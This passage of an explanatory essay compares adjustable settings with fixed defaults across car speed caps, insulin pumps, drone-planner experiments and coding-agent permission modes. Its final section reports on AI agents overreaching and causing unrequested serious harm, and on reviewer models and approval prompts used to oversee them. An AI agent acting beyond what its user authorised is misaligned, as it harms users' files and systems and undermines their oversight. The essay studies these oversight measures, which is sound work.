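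A cap set relative to the speed limit works only if the system reads the limit correctly. In July 2026 the Belgian group Johanna.be drove about 400 km with FSD and found that it averaged 44 km/h on the tested stretches with a limit of 30, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026). The screen often showed a limit of 50 even when the system had recognised the 30 sign. With that error, a margin of 10% would permit 55 km/h, 83% over the real limit, and a margin of zero would still permit 50. Johanna.be campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists and tested for only three days, but the error doesn't depend on the driver's preference, so taking the choice away from the driver wouldn't have prevented it. In October 2026, NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis, which drive themselves,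 speed past schools (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026).

### Glucose targets in insulin pumps

With automated insulin pumps, by contrast, the person who chooses the setting usually bears the risk. A sensor measures glucose every few minutes, and software adjusts the flow of insulin to bring glucose towards a target. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages the body over years, while too much can make it dangerously low within the hour, and a severe low can cause confusion or unconsciousness. A lower target should therefore mean less time with high glucose and more time with low glucose. Manufacturers fix the range of targets, and users choose within it, usually with a clinician.

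Forlenza, DeSalvo and colleagues (2024) analysed the manufacturer's records of the Omnipod 5 insulin pump in *Real-World Evidence of Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System Use in 69,902 People with Type 1 Diabetes*. The pump allows glucose targets from 110 to 150 milligrams per decilitre. Time in range is the share of the day with glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre.

| Average target (mg/dL) | Median time in range |
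|---|---|
| 110 | 68.8% |
| 120 | 61.3% |
| 130–150 | 53.6% |

Median time below 70 was under 1.13% in every group, or about 16 minutes a day. From these figures, the lowest target seems better, with almost no trade-off. More than half of the users, 37,640, had an average target of 110, the lowest the pump permits, so the manufacturer's minimum may have determined the target for many of them.

But the users chose their own targets, often for reasons that also affect the results. Younger users, whose glucose is often harder to control, were more likely to have higher targets. People with frequent lows tend to pick a higher target to avoid them, which can hide the trade-off completely. Suppose half of all users are prone to lows and would spend 3% of the day below 70 with a target of 110, but 1% with a target of 130. The other half would spend 1% of the day below 70 with a target of 110. If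 the first half choose 130 and the second half choose 110, the records will show 1% for both groups. A manufacturer who concluded that the target makes no difference and set everybody to 110 would double the average time below 70 to 2%.

It is better to compare the same people at both settings. In *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System Pivotal Trial in Adolescents and Adults with Type 1 Diabetes*, Carlson, Sherr and colleagues (2022) had 157 people use a different pump, with targets of 100 and 120 for about 45 days each. Time in range was 74.5% over the whole period and 75.4% with the lower target, which implies about 73.6% with the higher one. A target 20 units lower therefore raised time in range by roughly two percentage points, while in the Omnipod records a 10-unit difference went with a 7.5-point gap. Time below 70 was 2.3% over the whole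 period and did not rise with the lower target.

The contrast suggests that most of the larger gap may come from who chose which target, but it can't show exactly how much because the pumps and the participants also differed. The trial assigned the targets, so it can't show whether people who pick their own do better than people who have to accept a good default. Answering that takes a controlled comparison of fixed and adjustable systems. Crash counts for Tesla's profiles would mislead in the same way as the pump records, since drivers who select Mad Max probably differ from those who select Chill in the roads they drive, how rushed they are and how closely they watch.

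### What to fix and what to leave open

The examples suggest that designers should first remove from the adjustable range whatever the law settles. They should then set a ceiling, a floor or both where the choice could harm people who have no say in it. The operator can choose from what remains if there is time to do so, either in the moment or in advance, and if the operator can understand the consequences.

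| Setting | Treatment | Reason | If nobody chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting at a stop sign | Fixed | The law requires it and other road users rely on it | The car halts |
| Delay of the take-off fire warning | Fixed | Pilots have no time to adjust it and no evident reason to | The same delay for every pilot |
| Weight on a passenger's life in an unavoidable crash | Fixed, or adjustable only towards protecting others | A selfish setting moves the risk to people who never agreed to it | Every life counts equally |
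| Car's speed above the limit | At most adjustable within a small margin, where the law allows one | Others share the risk, and the system may misread the limit | No margin, restored at every start |
| Drone's crash limit | Adjustable from 3% to 5%, with a second person's approval outside that | The ceiling protects people underneath and the floor protects the hiker | 5%, with launch after 30 seconds of silence |
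| Glucose target | Adjustable within a tested range, with a clinician's advice | The user bears most of the risk, and people differ in how prone they are to lows | The target agreed with the clinician |
| Free parking or a space near the door | Freely adjustable | A bad choice costs the driver a few minutes or coins | The last choice, with an easy way to change it |

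## Testing adjustable settings against a fixed default

The insulin-pump studies could not show whether adjusting a setting helps operators, because they did not assign some people a fixed default and others an adjustable setting. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012) did so using a simulator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Theirs is probably the most direct comparison available.

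### Four vehicles and three ways to set the goals

Thirty people, 28 of them students, each directed four simulated vehicles: two unarmed aircraft, a boat and an armed aircraft. They searched for ten hidden, moving targets, tracked the ones they found, and destroyed hostile ones when their orders allowed it. A planner assigned tasks to the vehicles, and the operator could accept, modify or reject each plan. Only the operator could identify targets and approve strikes.

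Three groups of ten people each used a different version of the planner. The fixed-weight group used the simulator's original objective function, which favoured plans that covered many high-priority tasks and reached them quickly. The other two groups used a new objective function with five goals: covering area, carrying out the operator's search requests, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. The single-goal group could select one goal at a time, and the combination group could select any number. Selected goals had a weight of 1 and unselected goals a weight of 0.05, except that destroying hostile targets had a weight of 0 when unselected, so that the planner would not propose strikes the operator hadn't asked for. Clare and colleagues avoided sliders to prevent people from anchoring to a starting value.

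Everyone flew two 20-minute missions. In one, the orders were to track every target found and destroy every hostile one. In the other, the orders changed every five minutes. The last column of the table is derived from the orders.

| Minute | Orders | Goals that match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cover as much area as possible; tracking matters little; no strikes | Area |
| 5 | Search two named quadrants, then track known targets; no strikes | Search requests, tracking |
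| 10 | Track all targets, then save fuel, then destroy hostile targets | Tracking, fuel, strikes |
| 15 | Destroy all hostile targets | Strikes |

The single-goal group could match the first and last orders exactly, but for the orders in between, it had to ignore some goals or keep switching between them. *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Clare, 2010), a master's thesis on the same experiment, gives the averages.

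| Result | Fixed weights | Single goal | Any combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found, stable orders | 72% | 87% | 84% |
| Targets found, changing orders | 90% | 91% | 89% |
| Targets found in the first five minutes, changing orders | 5.8 | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Questions about the mission answered correctly, changing orders | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Unknown targets reclassified correctly, changing orders | 47% | 77% | 90% |
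| Confidence from 1 to 5, stable orders | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Changes to the goals per mission | Not possible | 28.3 | 12.4 |
| Operators who broke the rules of engagement | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The groups did not differ significantly in area covered, targets found, time spent tracking or hostile targets destroyed. The combination group was more confident than the fixed-weight group and had better situation awareness, judging by its answers and its reclassification of targets. It also seemed to have more attention to spare. Nearly four minutes into the mission with changing orders, its members answered a message in 9 seconds on average, compared with 22 for the fixed-weight group. But the combination group was not significantly more satisfied with the planner's plans, and one member wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things."

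The single-goal group found more targets early, when finding targets was the top priority, but had lost its lead by the end of the mission. Its members changed the goal about every 42 seconds, compared with every 97 seconds in the combination group, and four of the ten complained in writing that they could select only one goal. All three operators who destroyed a target while strikes were forbidden were in this group. Clare and colleagues suspect that the frequent switching led to mistakes. That is plausible, but if three of the 30 people broke the rule for reasons unrelated to the interface, all three would be in the same group about 9% of the time.

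### What ten people per group can show

The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the groups performed equally well. With ten people per group, the true difference between two groups must be about 1.3 standard deviations for an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. For the share of targets found under stable orders, that is nearly 18 percentage points, or almost two of the ten targets. The combination group found 12 points more than the fixed-weight group under stable orders (95% confidence interval about −1 to 25) and one point less under changing orders (about −10 to 8).

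The single-goal group led by 15 points under stable orders, with an interval of about 5 to 25, which excludes zero. The overall test combined this mission with one in which every group found about nine of the ten targets, so no interface could have helped much there. A comparison picked out after seeing the results can suggest a hypothesis for the next experiment, but it is weak evidence that the hypothesis is true.

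The significant results need as much caution. Clare counted about 36 statistical tests. If the interfaces and missions had made no difference at all and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would have been

1 − 0.95³⁶ = 0.84, or 84%.

Clare also applied a stricter threshold to account for the number of tests. The combination group still rated their own performance and confidence significantly higher than the fixed-weight group rated theirs, and the single-goal group still made significantly more changes, but the improvement in situation awareness was no longer significant. The mission with changing orders seems to have included only two questions per person, so 95% and 70% would mean 19 and 14 correct answers out of 20. Several of the tests, including those on the ratings, treated each person's two missions as if they came from different people, which makes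 the evidence look stronger than it is.

### Separating a poor default from good judgement

Even a large and certain difference would not have shown that the operators' judgement caused it. Clare and colleagues acknowledge that participants may simply have set better weights than the designers had. This is a serious possibility because the fixed-weight group had a different objective function and could not adjust it, and the researchers had chosen the five new goals because they related directly to the measures used to judge operators. The gap in targets found was also largest under stable orders, when operators could have kept one good set of weights for the whole mission.

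The fixed-weight planner was also at a disadvantage because it kept proposing strikes when the orders forbade them, and all ten operators had to cancel at least one. Cancelling changed the target's label from hostile to unknown, and many operators didn't change it back, so Clare left the fixed-weight group out of the comparison of strikes under changing orders. The same flaw may have lowered the group's score for reclassifying unknown targets, although the group also scored lower under stable orders, at 40% compared with 65% for the combination group. The comparison would have been fairer if the fixed default had stopped proposing strikes when they were banned.

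Further arms, meaning groups that each use a different version of the system, could separate these explanations.

| Arm | Who sets the weights | What a gain over the previous arm would show |
|---|---|---|
| Original default | Designers, without tuning | |
| Tuned default | Designers, after trying many settings on practice missions | The original default was poor |
| Automatic switching | Designers, with one set of weights for each order | Changing the weights with the orders helps |
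| Adjustable weights | The operator | The operator's own judgement helps |

Suppose the four arms found 72%, 83%, 84% and 84% of the targets. Nearly all of the 12-point gain would come from better tuning, which the designers could have done without giving operators any control. If the results were instead 72%, 73%, 74% and 84%, operators would be contributing something the designers' rules did not. The tuned default and the arms after it should use the same new objective function, so that they differ only in who sets the weights and when.

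Automatic switching is easy to build when the orders come from a short list. At minute 10, for example, the software would turn on tracking, fuel and strikes. The rescue service could write a rule that lowers the drone's crash limit to 1% during school hours. An operator should have an advantage mainly in situations that no rule covers, such as a crowd gathering under route A, so a comparison without such situations would favour the automatic version.

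Designers would have to tune the default on missions that aren't used in the experiment, because weights tuned on the test missions would look better than they are. Clare suggests running many simulations with a model of a human operator, but warns that the best settings are hard to define when priorities keep changing.

A fifth arm could replay and display the settings another operator had chosen in the same mission. If people in that arm knew as much about the mission as those who chose for themselves, the display would explain the better situation awareness. If they knew less, choosing would be the more likely cause.

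### Operators with priorities of their own

Clare and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues, in which six people planned a mission for several unmanned aircraft before it began. Some interfaces let them change the weights on five factors: target value, risk, missiles used, distance and mission time. The instructions encouraged them to aim for high target value and a short mission. The plans that best met those two goals came from an interface without adjustable weights. But participants gave the highest ratings to the interface that offered the most control and trusted its plans more.

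Six people are too few to establish which interface was better. They said afterwards that they had applied their own risk tolerance and considered more than time and target value, so some of the plans that seemed worse may have been good plans for a different purpose.

The same could happen with the drone. Suppose the operator is told to maximise the hiker's survival, but the operator's own weight on a crash, λ, is 2. This operator chooses B over A, and the choice loses 3.6 points by the stated goal but gains 6.4 by the operator's own priorities. Researchers who measured only survival would count B as a mistake, while those who used only the operator's priorities would count it as a success, even if the rescue service had good reasons for its instructions. An experiment should report both results, because a gap between them may mean the operators misunderstood the goal or disagreed with it.

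### Who achieved the gains from human guidance

Cummings, How and colleagues report in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* that human guidance improved a planner's performance by up to 50%. They used the same simulation system with a fixed objective function, and operators guided the planner by requesting searches and changing which tasks it included in the plan. The experiment therefore did not test adjustable weights.

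Prompts to review a new plan came every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Only nine of the 31 participants consistently responded to them as instructed. Cummings and colleagues compared these nine with a single operator who approved every plan immediately and never requested a search, so the planner ran almost alone. The nine changed about 30% of the plans. They found up to 50% more targets and covered up to 30% more area than that operator, but they did not measurably improve tracking or destroy more hostile targets.

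The gain is hard to interpret because Cummings and colleagues analysed only nine of the 31 people, and gave those nine's better performance as a reason for doing so. If 31 equally skilled people had scores that differed only by luck, the nine highest would still average about one standard deviation above the mean. The researchers sorted people by cooperation, not score, so the bias is probably smaller than that. But a rescue service that gives all its operators a new interface will get the average result across all of them, including those who ignore the prompts. According to Cummings and colleagues, earlier research found that operators who refuse to work with the automation can lower the whole system's performance.

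The planner's limitations explain part of the gain. It looked only four waypoints ahead when it searched, because computation grows exponentially with path length, so a person could see distant unsearched areas that it would miss. It also did better when it replanned less often, since the vehicles then spent more time searching. With prompts every 120 seconds, the nine operators no longer covered significantly more area than the obedient operator, although they still found over 20% more targets. Some of the gain in area covered may therefore have come from operators compensating for overly frequent replanning, which the designers could have fixed themselves.

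### Feeling in control and doing better

Adjustable settings can also improve results by making people more willing to use a good system. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) reports three studies in which people had a financial incentive to forecast accurately and could use either their own forecasts or an imperfect algorithm's. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. According to the abstract, this preference held even when the studies severely restricted how much people could change the forecasts.

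This can work even if the modifications themselves do harm. Suppose the algorithm's average error is 10, people's own average error is 14, and people's changes raise the algorithm's error to 11. If half of them use an algorithm they cannot change and 80% use one they can, the average errors are:

no changes allowed: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 14 = 12.0

changes allowed: 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 14 = 11.6.

In the experiment with four vehicles, this benefit had little chance to appear because operators could not assign vehicles to tasks directly and had to work through the planner. If rescue operators will be able to ignore the planner and draw their own routes, the test should let them do so. The benefit also depends on how much people initially distrust the system. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement, and point out how widely people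 already rely on algorithmic advice.

Other experiments have found that people feel more in control without doing better. *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface for instructing a two-armed robot in plain language. The robot's software turns an instruction such as "clean up the table" into a series of steps, which the user can try in a simulation before the robot carries them out. Thirty-five people each did one kitchen task with three versions of the interface. One version hid the steps, one showed only an outline, and the full version let people see and edit every step.

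| Average | Steps hidden | Outline only | Full view with editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived control | 3.15 | | 3.50 |
| Perceived transparency | 4.34 | | 4.77 |
| Workload from 0 to 100 | | 29.9 | 37.9 |
| Plan revisions | 3.7 | 3.8 | 6.9 |

The table gives only the averages reported in the paper's text. The full version gave people a greater sense of control than the version with hidden steps. It was also more work than the outline, but significantly so only for the easiest task, clearing the table, where some participants found the editing unnecessary. Task success and usability ratings did not differ significantly between the versions. Schroder and colleagues conclude that people need both to see the steps and to edit them. But perceived control did not differ significantly between the outline and the full version, so the experiment doesn't show that editing adds anything to seeing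 the outline.

In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with 24 people who used an AI agent to build spreadsheets. Participants preferred a version that first asked them questions and showed an editable plan, but the finished spreadsheets did not differ notably. Preferences can also depend on the task. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), 52% of participants preferred the most detailed visual display when a robot was shelving items, but only 16% preferred it when the robot was sorting them. Rescue operators may therefore prefer one interface during an easy demonstration and another during a search in bad weather.

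A preference for control still matters to the people who use the system every day, and it may affect whether they use it at all. But researchers should report it separately from patient outcomes, because neither is a substitute for the other.

### Choosing the measures

A test of the rescue drone's interface needs measures of the outcome and of how the operator reached it.

| Measure | How to obtain it for the drone |
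|---|---|
| Outcome by the operator's own priorities | Establish λ before the missions, then score each chosen route with it |
| Outcome by a common standard | Expected survival, calculated in the same way for everyone |
| Harm to others | Expected number of people hit under the flight path |
| Rule violations | Flights over closed areas or above the permitted crash limit |
| Proper use and correct rejection | Share of right recommendations accepted and share of wrong ones refused |
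| Time | Seconds from the alert to the launch |
| Workload | NASA-TLX after each block of missions, and response times to radio messages |
| Situation awareness | Questions about the weather, the routes and other patients while the screen is blank |

Researchers have to measure operators' own priorities in a separate procedure before the missions. If they inferred those priorities from the slider positions during the test, every operator with a slider would appear to have followed their priorities perfectly. The test could follow the design of *Preference-Guided Multi-Objective UI Adaptation* (2025), in which participants arranged a screen layout freely in one task and followed given objectives in another. The free task tests whether a tool still helps when some of people's preferences are missing from the formula, and the other tests how well they can use it to reach a known goal. In a drone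 test, half the missions could use priorities supplied by the researchers, as in the Adverb Palette study, and half could leave them to the operator.

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a questionnaire that measures workload with six ratings, including mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. It is quick, but people use its scales differently, and it misses changes within a mission. Response times to a secondary task, such as the messages in Clare's experiment, can show those changes. Situation awareness also needs an objective measure. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people reported higher situation awareness with touch-based signals than with a visual display alone, without an increase in workload. But they rated their own understanding, using a questionnaire called the Situation Awareness Rating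 Technique. An operator who has missed a storm warning will not know to give a low rating, so questions with correct answers are more reliable.

Researchers can reduce the effect of luck by scoring each chosen route by its expected survival rate instead of counting how many simulated hikers survive. Suppose one interface raises survival by two percentage points. If the simulator decides at random who lives and the researchers count survivors, they would need about 6,700 flights per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they score expected survival instead, and those scores have a standard deviation of four percentage points, they would need about 63 independent flights per arm. This only works if the probabilities used to score the routes are correct, which researchers can guarantee in a simulator but not in the field.

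Researchers should also choose one main measure in advance. With eight measures, four arms and several kinds of mission, some comparison will almost certainly look significant by chance, as the 36 tests in Clare's thesis illustrate.

### How many operators

The sample size depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose a team wants to repeat the experiment with four vehicles and would care about a difference of five percentage points in targets found. The standard deviations under stable orders, 11.4 for fixed weights and 15.1 for the combination group, average to about 13.4. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people per group is approximately

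n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ² = 2 × 7.84 × 13.4² / 5² ≈ 113.

Here σ is the standard deviation. Detecting a 5-point difference takes 226 people for two groups or 452 for four, before correcting for multiple comparisons. Detecting a 2.5-point difference would take four times as many. A team that cared only about differences of at least 12 points would need about 20 people per group.

The experiment would need far fewer people if everyone used both interfaces, because comparing each person's two scores removes much of the variation in skill. With a correlation of 0.5 between those scores, 57 people in total would be enough to detect the five-point difference. However, experience with one interface can affect results with the other. Somebody who has spent a morning setting weights may think about goals differently when the weights are fixed in the afternoon. Half the participants should therefore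 start with each interface, and the researchers should also compare results from the first sessions alone.

Estimating how often rare mistakes happen requires a larger sample than estimating average performance. Nobody in the combination group broke the rules of engagement, but the group had only ten people, and a true violation rate of 26% would still produce that result about one time in 20. Even with no violations among 57 people, the true rate could be about 5%. A rescue service worried about one serious error in a thousand missions cannot measure that rate in an experiment of ordinary size, so it needs technical limits on what the interface accepts and monitoring after launch.

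The choice of conditions to compare also affects what a small experiment can reveal. *SAPS* (2026) tests three ways of combining a person's remote control of a robot with a trained control program against each used alone. With 13 people and a physical robot, the program alone succeeded in 8.3% of attempts and the person alone in 34.5%, while the three combinations succeeded in 64% to 77%. Differences this large can show up even in a small group. A drone test could include operators who draw their routes without a planner, to check whether the planner helps at all.

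### Missions, mistakes and real operators

If every recommendation in a test is right, the operators who accept everything without looking will get the best scores. The missions should therefore include some wrong recommendations, and some calm cases in which it is best to leave the default alone. Each operator could fly twelve missions with each interface.

| Missions | Situation | What it tests |
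|---|---|---|
| 4 | Calm weather and a right recommendation | Whether operators leave a good setting alone |
| 3 | A crowd under the recommended route that only the operator knows about | Correct rejection |
| 2 | Wind doubles the crash probabilities before take-off | Whether the setting still selects a route the operator wants |
| 2 | Wind drops and a better route becomes available | Whether operators notice improvements |
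| 1 | No route satisfies the limit | Whether operators relax the limit or ground the drone |

The order of the missions should vary between operators. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), people supervised groups of drones that grew or shrank. When the group shrank, their workload tended to stay as high as before or rise, as if some of the earlier effort carried over. A test that always went from calm to difficult conditions would miss this effect. Operators who see three wrong recommendations in twelve missions, many more than a good planner should make, will probably check more carefully than they would in ordinary service. One remedy is to add a longer session with very few errors, which takes more time but is closer to normal work.

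A single session can also exaggerate the burden of a new interface. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) followed people over three days as they used displays for automated cars. Their mental load fell from the first day to the second but not significantly after that. Participants in the SHRIMP study also became more successful with experience. An adjustable setting takes more learning than a fixed default, so testing it over two or three sessions on different days would be fairer.

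Tests should also use realistic time pressure. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) reviews research showing that people in a hurry consider fewer alternatives, rely more on intuition and may use decision support inappropriately. But experts often have rules of thumb that work well under pressure. Students with unlimited time could therefore do better than rescue operators in some ways and worse in others, and it isn't obvious which interface the difference would favour.

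The evidence on military experience is mixed. Clare and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with the same simulator in which it made no difference to performance or workload. In Cummings and colleagues' experiment, none of the nine cooperative operators had served in the military, and participants who had served had negative attitudes towards unmanned vehicles. Researchers should therefore recruit from the people who will use the system, and include everyone they recruit in the analysis, even those who ignore the prompts or never change the settings.

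After the simulator tests, the rescue service could run a trial in which the drone flies its tuned default on real missions while an operator at a second screen records what they would have chosen, so that no patient's treatment depends on the new interface. The service could compare the two choices by expected survival and by risk to people under the route, and ask the operator afterwards about each disagreement. Some of the reasons will probably be missing facts, such as a sports day, that the designers can add to the default. Others will concern how much a crash matters, which more data about the routes cannot settle.

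## Language-model agents that ask before acting

A language-model agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to carry out a task described in ordinary words. Many of these agents, especially those that write software, ask a person to approve an action before they take it.

The rescue drone's planner chooses from five routes, and conventional software computes the figures for each. An agent with a command line can compose any command, so nobody can list its options in advance, and an option can be Pareto-optimal only among those the model proposed. The risk of a command usually has no number, because nobody has tried the same command 1,000 times on the same computer. Sukkerd and colleagues' explanations took their figures from the planner, but a language model writes its own description of each option, and if it has misunderstood a command, it will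 probably misdescribe it as well. If an agent makes 40 requests an hour and each takes 15 seconds to answer, the operator spends ten minutes of every hour answering them.

### Permission modes and their defaults

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. Developers of coding agents let users make part of that choice through permission settings. The table compares two widely used products, drawing on Anthropic's *permission modes* for Claude Code and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* for Codex as of June 2026.

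| Setting | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Manual mode asks before most edits, commands and network access | The strictest policy asks before anything except reading that is known to be safe |
| Approve by category | Edits in the working folder go ahead, and the user can write rules that allow, block or ask about particular commands | The user keeps some kinds of prompt and has the software refuse the rest |
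| Act alone within limits | In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user | The agent works freely inside a sandbox and asks before leaving it |
| Default | Auto mode in most interactive sessions | Sandbox with edits allowed if the folder is under version control, otherwise read-only |

A sandbox is a barrier that the operating system enforces. Here it surrounds the project's folder and blocks network access. OpenAI recommends giving the agent more freedom where version control is in use, presumably because version control keeps earlier versions of files. The default then depends partly on whether the user could undo a mistake.

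Claude Code started in Manual mode until 14 August 2026, when Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers. It later did the same for every plan. In auto mode, a reviewing model blocks actions such as mass deletion in cloud storage unless the user has specifically authorised them. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. Codex sends approval requests to the user by default, but the user can route them to a reviewer agent instead. That agent can let low- and medium-risk actions through, but it requires clear authorisation for high-risk actions and refuses critical ones. According to OpenAI, the user must still give Codex permission to use each program it operates on the user's screen.

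None of these modes lets the user specify how much damage they would accept for a given benefit. They determine who approves an action, so on Sheridan and Verplank's scale Manual mode is at level 5 and auto mode at about level 7. The developers set the trade-off when they wrote the reviewer's list of forbidden actions and its risk categories, although organisations can change parts of them. Auto mode removes most approval prompts and also discourages the agent from stopping to ask clarifying questions. A user might want to control these separately, since someone tired of approving commands may still want the agent to ask which of two designs they prefer.

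Naming the modes is also difficult. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, first planned to ask developers about autonomy using five levels based on the user's role, from operator to observer. People who tried the draft survey found the levels hard to interpret, and the researchers replaced them with a plain scale from close supervision to independent work.

### One request, shown two ways

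Suppose the rescue service's flight database has nearly filled its disk. The operator tells an agent to clean up the database and free at least 50 gigabytes. A bare approval prompt might show one line, `DELETE FROM flights WHERE purpose = 'test' AND year < 2026`, and two buttons, "Allow" and "Deny".

An operator who can read the command will see that it deletes old test flights. The prompt doesn't show that these include 900 of the 1,000 flights that route B's crash figure is based on, or that there is no backup. As with a rejected route, pressing "Deny" doesn't tell the agent what was wrong. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and file systems, and attributes the problem in 31 of them partly to prompts that showed a command instead of its effects.

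The same request could appear as a choice.

| Option | Benefit | Reversible? | Likely damage if it is a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move old test flights to an archive | Frees 60 GB after an hour of copying | Yes, in about an hour | Reports on old flights fail until somebody restores them |
| Remove exact duplicates after a backup | Frees 20 GB | Yes, for 30 days | Hardly any |
| Delete old test flights | Frees 60 GB at once | No | The range for route B's crash risk widens from 2–4% to about 1–8.5% |

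Removing duplicates is the safest option but frees too little space. Archiving and deleting both free enough, so the operator has to decide whether saving an hour is worth the chance that somebody will need the records. Nobody knows that probability, which we can call *p*, but the operator can manage without an exact figure. Repeating 900 flights of 16 minutes would take 240 hours (and, at a 3% crash rate, about 27 drones). Restoring the archive would take one hour. Archiving therefore costs less time if

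1 + p < 240p, so p > 0.42%.

The operator only has to judge whether the chance is above roughly one in 240, and it surely is for the evidence behind a safety figure.

Conventional software should fill in some cells of such a table. It can count the affected records, measure the space and check that a backup restores. The model can propose and explain the options, and the interface could mark which entries rest only on the model's judgement.

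A table like this takes longer to read than one line, so showing one for every action would be tiresome. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that operates a web browser and sorts actions by whether the user can undo them. It always asks before uploading a file and never before scrolling a page. For actions in between, such as clicking a button, a separate model decides whether to ask. Irreversible actions seem to be rare. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), they made up about 0.8% of the actions that customers' agents took through the company's programming interface. That figure is rough because a language model classified the actions, often without access to the rest of the customer's system.

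### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably harmless. OpenAI's reviewer agent can't get tired, yet it approves about 99% of the requests it receives, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*.

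An experiment by Anthropic provides better evidence. The company paid 1,053 testers, through a research vendor, to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not why. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Anthropic also checked whether auto mode would have blocked the same command. The counts below follow from the published totals.

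| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Unless the timing of that command was random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may simply have been the ones who clicked through prompts fastest.

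The gap is so large that some of it would almost certainly remain in a stricter test. But the experiment measured only correct rejection, so a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic was evaluating a feature it was about to make the default.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence because users chose the mode, and they may have chosen manual approval mainly when working on live systems.

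Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. This figure may include developers who did so only for harmless actions such as file reads, where skipping the check is sensible. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems approved actions without close review more often than the others. Perhaps they used agents more, and so encountered more incidents and had more prompts to answer.

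Fatigue also leads people to turn prompts off. In Anthropic's data from mid-2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all permission checks. The file-system study attributes 80 of its 290 reports partly to automatic approval. Prompts annoying enough to be turned off can therefore leave people less protected than a default with fewer prompts.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises the only experiment that compares writing rules in advance with other ways of supervising an agent. In that experiment, by Yan, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some approved each action, some relied on a reviewing model, and some wrote policies about which consequences to allow. The policies blocked less overreach than either of the other methods, and people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions while the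 agent was running. Somebody who writes a policy for an agent has to imagine the possible harms first, unlike an operator who sets a crash limit for the drone and knows what kind of harm to expect.

### What users do as they gain experience

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, published in February 2026, shows how people used Claude Code when it still asked by default. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But the more experienced group also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop.)

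Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and intervening. The figures fit that interpretation, but the study didn't establish that individual users changed. It covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been different from the start. The figures also can't be compared directly with usage since August, because under the new default a session without prompts may mean only that the user left the setting alone, as people often do.

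The agent also stopped on its own, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 13% were to clarify a vague request and 11% were to get approval, not counting the permission prompts that the software imposed. A language model classified these reasons, and Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may have stopped at the wrong moments or asked unnecessary questions.

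### Planning together

People seem to look harder at plans than at single commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of permission requests. Some of those rejections are probably just requests for changes, since users make these by declining the plan. Even so, a plan comes before the work and usually covers many actions, so it is a natural place for a user to state a preference.

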